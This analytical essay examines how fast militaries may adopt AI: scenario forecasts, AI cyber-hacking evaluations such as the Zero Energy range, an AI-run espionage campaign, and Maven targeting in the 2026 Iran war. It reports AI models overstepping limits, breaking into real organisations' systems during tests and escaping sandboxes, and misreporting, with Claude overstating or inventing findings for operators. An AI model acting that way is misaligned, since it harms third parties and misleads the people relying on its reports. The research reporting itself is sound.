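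Only the last row describes a military effect, and only vaguely. An arsenal can be obsolete because a rival has something better or merely because something better has become possible, and the two cases call for different responses. Situational Awareness says only that the United States would have to replace its entire arsenal. It gives no date for an attack that shuts down a rival's forces by hacking, the loss of a submarine fleet or the arrival of a billion drones, and it doesn't say which would come first.

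Both scenarios leave little time for manufacturing. In *Situational Awareness*, the sensors, drones and interceptors have to follow superintelligence within a few years at most, and *AI 2027* allows about a year. Both give far more argument for when superintelligence will arrive than for how soon the weapons will follow, though their military claims depend on both.

The political step in the middle of the timetable may be the weakest. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the dated forecasts more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner expected a security clampdown, but the American government has loosened its controls on chip exports and companies have signed commercial deals abroad. The government project he forecast is not due until 2027 or 2028, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. In his scenario, superintelligence reaches the armed forces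 through this project. If it came late, private companies might have the research ability for some time before any military could turn it into weapons.

### What a rival does while it waits

A delay between superintelligence and new weapons gives the weaker side an opportunity. Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that countries will have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI datacentres before the enemy turns its superintelligence into a physical advantage, such as drone swarms or impenetrable missile defence. That incentive lasts longer if the factories take longer.

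Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base a theory of deterrence on the same incentive. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect superintelligence to speed up military innovation in general, and worry it could produce a superweapon that upends nuclear deterrence. They call their proposed remedy Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, each state holds back from an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone because it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt, starting perhaps with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on datacentres.

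Under MAIM, the function that matters first is sabotage, along with the spying needed to know when to carry it out, rather than the weapons research that is decisive in *Situational Awareness*. Strategic effect also depends less on absorbing AI, because a state could wreck a datacentre with the missiles and hackers it has today. A country that had hardly absorbed AI could therefore still stop one that had. Whether such sabotage would work depends on cyber operations and on how well the datacentres are protected. Hendrycks and colleagues regard it as relatively easy, but in *AI 2027* the American attacks on DeepCent achieve little.

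Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have treated the early advantage and the later one as separate problems. Mitre, who works there, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2025 that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example was a "splendid first cyber strike", in which AI finds and exploits so many weaknesses that the victim cannot retaliate with its own cyberattack. This effect is much smaller than the one Aschenbrenner describes, because the victim could still retaliate with missiles. The strike would give a decisive advantage only if it also reached nuclear command systems.

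The same testimony, RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, describes a second problem, in which military balances shift as armed forces gain access to AGI and adopt it at scale. This shift would presumably arrive more slowly than a wonder weapon and give rivals more warning, because it requires large organisations to change how they work, while a wonder weapon requires only one group to use AI well once.

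*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., RAND, 2026) examines four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. It advises the US military to use AI in ways that favour mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and mission command, in which senior officers set the aim and let their subordinates decide how to reach it. Two of these recommendations fit badly with *Situational Awareness*. Deception would be poor advice if AI were about to make every submarine and missile launcher visible. Mass requires large numbers of physical weapons, so a military following the advice could not rely on software alone.

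Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, reject the premise that the first country to AGI must win, and warn that an all-out race based on it is itself dangerous. They recommend a strategy they call AGI Rideout, in which a country makes its own AI industry harder to disrupt and develops counters to whatever AI-enabled forces an adversary fields. The strategy makes most sense if new weapons take years to arrive, because the trailing country then has time to prepare. It would do little against a hacking attack that worked in an afternoon, unless the defences were already in place.

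The time could also be used for diplomacy. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents this scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, so its dates are not evidence for or against any forecast of military adoption.

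*Plan A* bears indirectly on the software-first pattern. Its economy keeps changing fast, and by the mid-2030s only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work. Machines would therefore be doing most of the country's work years before superintelligence existed. In the faster scenarios, a long wait for factories separates superhuman software from superhuman weapons. In *Plan A*, that wait might be largely over by the time a superhuman designer had weapons to build. A slower route to superintelligence could therefore shorten the time between superintelligence and the first superhuman weapons.

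### Fast and slow outlooks for 2026

The forecasts considered so far depend on AI that does not exist yet. *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, by McGuire, Duffy and colleagues, is about the current year. It collects short essays by six fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, who disagree with one another.

Chris McGuire expects 2026 to settle the argument over whether AI is mostly hype. If progress continues, he writes, military and intelligence agencies will use AI to find software vulnerabilities and plan operations with many steps, without a person directing each one. McGuire wrote the Council's list of four functions, which runs from cyber operations to weapons design, and he does not rank them. He does not name a new weapon or a rival force that would lose its value, so his forecast covers adoption but not its strategic effect.

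Michael Horowitz expects adoption to speed up too, but from a much lower base. He compares AI to electricity and the combustion engine, which affected almost everything without one breakthrough moment. At the start of 2026 he judged that the Pentagon was still mostly experimenting, even with proven kinds of AI. It was pushing the newest models for office work but had not put enough money into AI nearer the battlefield, or into the testing commanders would need to trust it. Congress had voted billions of dollars for these purposes, and Horowitz thought the remaining obstacle was the department's leadership.

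Other essays in the collection add reasons for delay unrelated to factories. Vinh Nguyen argues that organisations cannot see how AI behaves inside their own work, so they cannot check that it is doing what they want. This problem affects intelligence agencies as much as air forces. Jessica Brandt points out that the Pentagon moved its main AI office down the hierarchy in 2025, and asks whether this will speed adoption or add another layer of bureaucracy. Adam Segal says China's People's Liberation Army wants AI to speed up communication and decision-making. If so, command may be an early priority there, though he does not say that it comes first.

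The view that AI will spread gradually is often called "normal technology", after an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Pruet and colleagues use the phrase for a world in which AI's capabilities improve gently as people put more resources into it. They also quote an argument by Kapoor and Narayanan that challenges the middle step of Aschenbrenner's route. AI can make good predictions from a mistaken theory, and researchers who get good predictions have less reason to look for a better theory. A field's predictions could then become more accurate every year without researchers understanding the subject any better. A navy, for example, might get excellent software for interpreting today's sonar but no new way of sensing a submarine.

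Other sceptics point out that science has become less productive for its size as the number of papers has grown, so more output may not mean more discovery. People who expect faster science hope that AI will connect separate fields, continuously recheck old results and run the cycle of hypothesis and experiment with less human help. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues thought the case for faster science was getting stronger by the day, though good measurements were scarce.

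However, the military could still be slow to adopt AI even if science advanced quickly. Horowitz's reasons for slow diffusion are budgets, testing and management, which would still apply if a laboratory produced a new sensor every week. Adoption could also be uneven. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, such as cybersecurity. Cyber operations could then change abruptly while most of the military adopted AI as gradually as other office equipment.

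The fast and slow outlooks therefore both predict that militaries will adopt AI for work at a computer before work on the battlefield, so seeing that order in practice would not show which outlook is right. The length of the gap would be more informative. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* allow between one and a few years from superhuman designs to new arsenals, while Horowitz describes a department that has trouble fielding AI it already trusts.

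### The claims side by side

The table separates each account's claims from the equipment those claims would require. "Not ranked" means the author names several functions without ordering them.

| Account | First functions | Date | Claimed effect | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, main route | Weapons research | Superintelligence by 2030, arsenals obsolete by the early 2030s | Decisive advantage, even over nuclear forces | Robots, factories, sensors, drones, interceptors |
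| Aschenbrenner, shortcut | Hacking, small drone swarms, biological weapons; not ranked | Soon after superintelligence, no year given | Possibly the same | None stated for hacking |
| *AI 2027* | Cyber and data analysis | Contracts in late 2026, new weapons from 2028 | Fear of the new arsenals pushes both sides into agreements | Drones, missiles, converted factories |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Sabotage of rival AI projects | When a state bids for sole dominance | No state dares to make the bid | Datacentres that rivals can reach |
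| Mitre, first problem | Cyberattack, as an example | When AGI emerges | The victim cannot retaliate by cyberattack | None needed beyond computers in this example |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | No forecast, because it is a recommendation | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 | An agreement prevents a runaway race | An economy that machines mostly run by the mid-2030s |
| McGuire, in McGuire and colleagues | Cyber, intelligence analysis, logistics, weapons design; not ranked | 2026, if progress continues | Large but unspecified | None stated |
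| Horowitz, in McGuire and colleagues | Current push is in office work; the rest not ranked | 2026 | Gradual change, with superintelligence unlikely that year | None stated, but more money for battlefield AI and testing |

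## Cyber operations: from finding flaws to disabling an opponent

In *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent's isolated computing zone in February 2027 achieve little. In the slowdown ending, the two sides attack each other with much stronger models and partly succeed. By December 2027, sabotage and the threat of it slow DeepCent by about 25 per cent. This rises to 40 per cent by February 2028, when OpenBrain can assign hundreds of thousands of AI agents to sabotage.

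That 40 per cent loss comes partly from direct damage and partly from DeepCent's own precautions. Its engineers have to test each dataset many times in case someone has tampered with it. OpenBrain also slows down to guard against Chinese attacks, though it loses less.

A simple formula gives the size of the loss:

progress lost = slowdown × time

If DeepCent is slowed by 40 per cent for six months, it does only 3.6 months' work and loses 2.4 months of progress (0.4 × 6). A model that would have taken six months at full speed would take ten (6 ÷ 0.6). OpenBrain's gain is smaller if it is slowed too. At 10 per cent, an invented figure, OpenBrain would lose 0.6 months over the same period and gain 1.8 months on DeepCent.

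In a close race between two AI projects, 2.4 months is a long time. In February 2028, DeepCent's AI makes DeepCent's research 150 times faster. If that pace held, 2.4 months would bring as much progress as 30 years of research without AI.

But the sabotage only delays DeepCent's model, and China's radars, missiles and command posts keep working in the meantime. The threat of such a delay might be enough for the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. The delay itself falls far short of leaving an opponent blind and defenceless, the outcome the officials feared in August 2027, which would take successful attacks on a country's armed forces as well as its AI research.

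### Five steps

Suppose a navy wants an enemy's coastal radar network to go dark at four in the morning, as its ships approach. Its hackers have to complete five steps:

1. find a flaw in the software that the network uses;
2. gain access to the machines that run it;
3. stay undetected, perhaps for months;
4. make the radars fail at four o'clock, and keep them down until the ships have passed;
5. win something by it, which they will not do if the enemy has patrol aircraft or spare radars.

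Espionage requires only the first three steps and a way to extract the information, while sabotage meant to decide a battle requires all five. Nearly all the public evidence about AI concerns the first two steps, where progress has been very fast.

### Finding flaws and gaining access

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models hack without human help. Its simpler tests are puzzles that require a model to break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could solve an expert-level puzzle. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles.

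A puzzle tests one skill at a time, but a real intrusion may take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through from start to finish. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network where the designers planted a way in. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. In later AISI tests, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

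AISI has had to keep revising its estimate of how fast models' hacking ability is growing. It tracks the length of hacking task, measured in human expert time, that a model completes with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, nearly tripling each year. In February 2026 it cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth each year. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin.

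The latest and most impressive result comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December 2026, which describes tests on the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building and securing it, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design, and nobody planted a route in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the aim was to see whether a model could discover an attack path by itself. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

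| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

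AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. That condition does suit an assessment of military use, since an armed force would presumably want a model without those safeguards.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several features of the test that matter more. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding, so the runs show nothing about whether a model could avoid discovery, keep its access or do damage on a live network. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no real users. A setup error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The test is therefore strong evidence about finding flaws and moving through a network, weaker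 evidence about breaking in from outside, and no evidence about the later steps of an attack. It may also understate the models' abilities, because AISI regards the results as a minimum.

Tests by developers and their contractors agree with this picture. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability "Critical", its highest level, if the model can do either of two things without human help. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems. The second is to invent and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach that level. The Zero Energy results support the rating on the second condition.

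The security company Irregular tested the same model on current commercial software and hardware, again with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63 per cent on easy challenges and 30 per cent on medium ones, up from 14 and 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did better than Sol on a set of smaller tasks that includes evading detection, which is some evidence of progress on the third step.

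Anthropic's models have also improved. According to the company's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber results of any model it had released. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, was better at finding flaws.

*AI 2027* placed a model slightly below the best human hackers in February 2027. Zero Energy has no human score, so it cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra has passed the best human hackers. But the model can break through a carefully designed network in an afternoon for the price of a restaurant meal, and many copies can run at once. These are the main qualities that the Defense Department in the story valued. For these two steps, the scenario's date looks about right or slightly late.

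### What spies have done with AI

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real operation. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored, and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

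Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, faster than any human team could. The human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack and deciding which data to take. In one example, Claude worked on a sequence of tasks for one to four hours, and the operators needed to spend only two to ten minutes on it.

The work that people still do limits how far such a group can expand. If they do 10 to 20 per cent of the work on each operation, the same staff can run at most five to ten times as many operations, however fast the AI is. That is a large gain for an intelligence service, but much smaller than one would expect from the number of AI copies.

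Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check everything. False reports are more dangerous in combat than in spying, where they waste some time, because a commander who is wrongly told that the enemy's radars are down may lose ships.

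Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, and it has an interest in showing that it catches misuse. But its account includes details that do not flatter its product. Relying on an American company also hurt the group, because Anthropic noticed the activity and banned the accounts over the following ten days. A military that ran its own model would not risk being banned by a provider, although its targets might still notice the attack.

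The models of 2026 are much better than the one in this campaign, and governments are probably still using them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions that suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous hacking against several government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government and gives little detail, so this is a lead and not yet a documented case.

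Both cases involved espionage, and neither group is known to have switched anything off. The cases therefore show AI helping with the first three steps but don't test whether it can help with the last two.

### The US Army's agents

The clearest public account of American military cyber agents is about defence. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel. It began by building agents for a few jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), it had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents. Cyber Protection Teams look for intruders on military networks and help remove them.

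The agents train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated practice network, before they work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's main network. People check each agent's work and retrain the agent before it moves on to the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says his staff treat each agent like a beginner and loosen the restrictions as it learns. He also says none of the agents has acted outside its limits.

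Some agents already work on a live network, so this is more than a trial on paper. It is probably not yet absorption, because a task force of about a dozen people is still deciding how far to trust the team it designed. The Army planned to announce two contracts that month for Project Griffin, a larger set of defensive agents, after receiving more than 100 proposals from companies.

Staff shortages give the Pentagon a strong reason to continue. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports an official's estimate of a 24,000-person shortfall in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. The department is making AI training compulsory for every cybersecurity job. Agents that did even a tenth of the routine work would roughly fill the gap, though people would still have to supervise them.

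American offensive units may be further ahead, but they publish little. As in *AI 2027*, the military is adopting AI early for cyber operations, but the publicly visible effort goes into protecting its own networks, whereas the scenario describes the department's enthusiasm for attack.

### Speed, intensity and control

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist, offers an explanation in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) of why the later steps are so hard. Cyber operations use an opponent's own systems against it, and they depend on secrecy. Once the victims notice, they can repair the flaw or disconnect the machine. Hackers therefore want three things that get in one another's way:

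- speed, meaning little time between the decision and the effect;
- intensity, meaning a large effect;
- control, meaning that the effect hits the intended target at the intended time and spares everything else.

Improving the speed, strength or control of a cyber operation tends to make the other two worse. A team in a hurry learns less about its target, so it must settle for a smaller effect or risk unintended damage. A team that wants a larger effect has to reach more machines, which takes longer and gives the victim more chances to notice. Maschmeyer concludes that cyber operations are usually too slow, too weak or too volatile to matter much strategically.

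He based the argument on Russian operations against Ukraine up to 2017. The same tension appears in Stuxnet, the American and Israeli operation against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, and in Russia's 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Years | Broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges | Spread to about 100,000 computers, with little damage outside Natanz |
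| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 | More than six months | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Good |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Months | More than $10 billion in damage | Poor, since it spread worldwide and hit Russian companies too |
| Viasat, 2022 | Not public | Tens of thousands of modems failed about an hour before the invasion | Good timing, but thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote connection |

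Stuxnet is the closest precedent for the attack on DeepCent, because its target, Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, was also cut off from the internet. Like the sabotage in *AI 2027*, Stuxnet delayed its victim's work. Iran replaced the broken centrifuges within months, and estimates of the delay to its nuclear programme range from almost nothing to about two years. The attack also needed someone to get the program into the plant, which computing power alone could not have done.

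The Ukrainian cases show how much the victims' response matters. In 2015 engineers restored the electricity by going to the substations and working the switches by hand. The 2022 Viasat attack carried out the fourth step well, coming at exactly the right moment, but it won nothing decisive. Ukrainian commanders still had other ways to communicate, and the Russian assault on Kyiv failed.

One reply to Maschmeyer is that his evidence comes from human hackers. Small teams had to choose between working fast and working carefully, but thousands of AI agents could study every part of a target at the same time. If so, an attacker could have more speed, intensity and control at once.

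The reply is convincing on speed. Although real targets are larger and better watched, GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy is far shorter than the months or years of preparation in the table. Speed also helps with secrecy, since it is easier to stay hidden for a day than for a year. A navy might no longer have to break into the radar network months in advance and hope to stay undetected.

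Timing is still a problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took about five hours, but half of its runs took more than fifteen. An attacker who needs the radars to fail at four in the morning therefore has to start before noon the previous day and then wait inside the network, which brings back the need to hide.

A larger attack makes both problems worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that blinding a country means disabling 20 separate systems at the same hour, and that each attack has a 90 per cent chance of working on time. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 work is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 82 per cent. Using different designs helps the defender, because systems that share software would tend to fail together.

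Using more agents also makes a campaign harder to keep secret. If each of 100 intrusions independently has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the whole campaign, the chance that at least one exposes it is about 87 per cent. Thousands of AI hackers are very useful for searching, but they leave more traces than a small team. An attacker could hold most of them back until the last moment, but would then know less about the targets.

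Control may be the hardest to improve. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found three cases of its own. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how, in each case, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems during a test. If agents did the same in a war, they could hit a neutral country's hospital, or expose an operation by attacking a target they had not been given.

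AI has therefore eased Maschmeyer's trade-off without removing it. An attacker can now prepare much faster for the same effect, which alone could make cyberattacks more common in war. Disabling a whole military would also require progress in stealth, timing and control, and there is far less evidence of that.

### Attack and defence as both sides improve

The models that find flaws for attackers also find them for defenders. In October 2026, security researchers reported two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, after auditing it with OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

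Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would strike before systems were repaired. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation by then.

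The defenders succeeded that time, but they had to restrict their own services to do it. DeepCent's repeated checks in *AI 2027* are a similar burden, because a credible threat can slow an organisation down before anyone carries it out.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), the paper that *AI 2027* relies on, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides in such a contest invest more, the extra effort often favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In software, a little searching turns up flaws that the other side has missed, but once both sides have searched enough to find nearly every flaw, the defender has already found most of those the attacker knows.

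Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share x of them. If the defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker is left with 100 × x × (1 − x) usable flaws. If the defender repairs only half the flaws it finds, the attacker is left with 100 × x × (1 − x/2).

| Share each side finds | Usable flaws, all known flaws repaired | Usable flaws, half of them repaired |
|---|---|---|
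| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

If people repair flaws promptly, the danger peaks when both sides find half the flaws and then almost disappears. The danger never falls if repairs are slow, however good the defender's AI becomes. Defence's later advantage therefore depends on people installing the fixes as well as on models finding the flaws.

The model leaves out the new flaws that come with new software, and the fact that attackers can also trick employees or steal passwords. It also leaves out that two sides using similar AI will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender because fewer are known only to the attacker.

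A lead in AI changes the result most. If the attacker finds 90 per cent of the flaws and the defender only 30 per cent, and the defender repairs all it finds, 63 usable flaws remain instead of 9. This is the strongest argument for the fear that a six-month lead could be enough. The recent tests show how quickly such a gap can open. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in every completed attempt. Sol might have done better with more time.

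Such gaps may also close quickly. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* assumed that the leading companies would stay a year or two ahead of the best open models, which anyone can download and run. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind in cyber ability, and AISI has since measured narrower gaps. It cautioned that open models might not make the same jumps as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

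In July 2026, British and American officials tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model and one of the strongest open models, for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In The Last Ones, a 32-step test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reports. The later steps are harder, so the step counts understate the real difference. Even so, the agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once given initial access.

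AI companies are trying to use the lead to help defenders. Anthropic offers the version of its latest model with fewer cyber restrictions only to organisations that apply and pass a check, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If banks and software companies can search their own systems before attackers have an equally good model, they start out knowing about a larger share of the flaws. This works only while the restricted models stay ahead of the open ones and the organisations act on what they find. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

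Armed forces may be slow to repair flaws. PHP's developers could publish a fix that anyone could install, but a navy may have to bring a ship into port, update the software and test every system connected to it. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office described a weapons programme that had fixed only 1 of the 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment. That programme would be worse off than the right-hand column of the table shows.

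Weapons are also harder to reach than websites. Many have no permanent internet connection, and an attacker needs a separate way into each type. A country with a large lead in AI might therefore know of many flaws in its opponent's weapons but be able to exploit only a few of those flaws when it attacked.

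## Intelligence analysis and targeting: the Iran war of 2026

Public evidence about AI in intelligence analysis and targeting includes its use in a war, whereas the evidence about cyber operations comes mostly from tests and espionage. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called its campaign Operation Epic Fury. In the first 24 hours, it used Anthropic's Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

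To help choose a target, an intelligence service collects data, recognises objects in it, combines the sources, judges what the enemy intends and gives the result to someone who decides. AI is much better at some of these tasks than at others.

### What the software did and what people did

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, is the fullest public description of Maven. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each possible target in satellite and drone images, and Maven shows the results on one map alongside radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and the number has grown since. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user picks a target, compares the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result without leaving the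 program.

| Part of the work | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Takes in data from existing sensors | Build, place and direct the sensors |
| Recognition | Marks objects in images | Check and correct the labels |
| Combining sources | Puts the data on one map | Decide how far to trust each source |
| Judging intentions | Summarises reports and drafts possible courses of action | Interpret the enemy's aims |
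| Use in decisions | Ranks aircraft and weapons for each target | Choose the targets and order the strikes |

A large staff works alongside the software. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the steps they follow. A commander asks for options, and intelligence officers build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. Specialists then match targets with munitions, lawyers advise, planners write a war plan, and operations staff turn it into orders. Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a March statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. Cooper also said that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds.

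Claude's own contribution is harder to establish. Kane and Chaudhry say it helped generate the targets. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps people operate Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. Defense One also points out that the software for combining data and assessing damage is older than any language model. CSIS reports that language models let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and find patterns across thousands of detections.

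IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that a Pentagon official also credited Grok, xAI's model. This seems to conflict with CSIS's account that Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language tools until then, although Grok may have worked in a different system. There is therefore strong evidence that Central Command relied on AI, but only weak evidence of how much any one language model contributed.

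Usage figures support the first point. According to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, classified use of Maven rose by 89 per cent in a month, and daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, which would mean 250,000 tokens per user per day, about as many as a heavy user of a commercial coding tool. The estimate assumes that the number of users kept doubling every six months, as Maven's developer, Palantir, says it has. Even if the estimate is too high, Maven's use went far beyond a trial. But the Pentagon declined to give examples of what Maven produced, and a count of tokens does not measure the quality of the work.

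### The pace of the strikes

Central Command published running totals during the war. The day 10 figure comes from Mobility Engineering's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*. The day 13 and day 29 figures come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026).

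| Period | Total targets by the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2–10 | 5,000 | 440 |
| Days 11–13 | 6,000 | 330 |
| Days 14–29 | 11,000 | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 13,000 | 220 |

The totals are rounded, and the averages hide busy days. On 10 March, for example, officials said the day would be the most intense yet. Still, the average pace fell in every period, even though the software presumably got no slower.

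Analysts disagree about how unusual the war's opening was. CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day ten times what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which would put the 2003 figure below 500. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless CSIS's tenfold figure refers to what a given number of staff can process.

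In a series of Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in 2003. Much of AI's benefit may therefore be saved labour. A rich military with thousands of trained targeters could already strike quickly without AI, though less quickly than with it.

After the first days, finding targets probably did not limit the campaign. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim, from a book on Project Maven, that the system can now handle 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, Central Command could have produced the whole campaign's target list in less than three days. Its forces took 38 days to strike the targets, averaging about 340 a day. They flew more than 11,000 combat flights in the first 29 days, roughly one for each target.

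Producing target lists faster does not increase the supply of bombs or aircraft. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that the war had shown a need to plan operations around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

Speed matters more for moving targets. Stanley says commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them within minutes, with possible targets already marked. If a missile launcher stays in one place for an hour, an image that takes three hours to arrive is useless, but one that takes ten minutes may arrive in time. The published totals do not separate mobile launchers from buildings, so they may not show the cases where speed mattered most.

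### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a death toll of 156, including 120 children, while Defense One gives 175. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, but its preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, according to a New York Times account cited by Defense One. The building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, and the school became a target.

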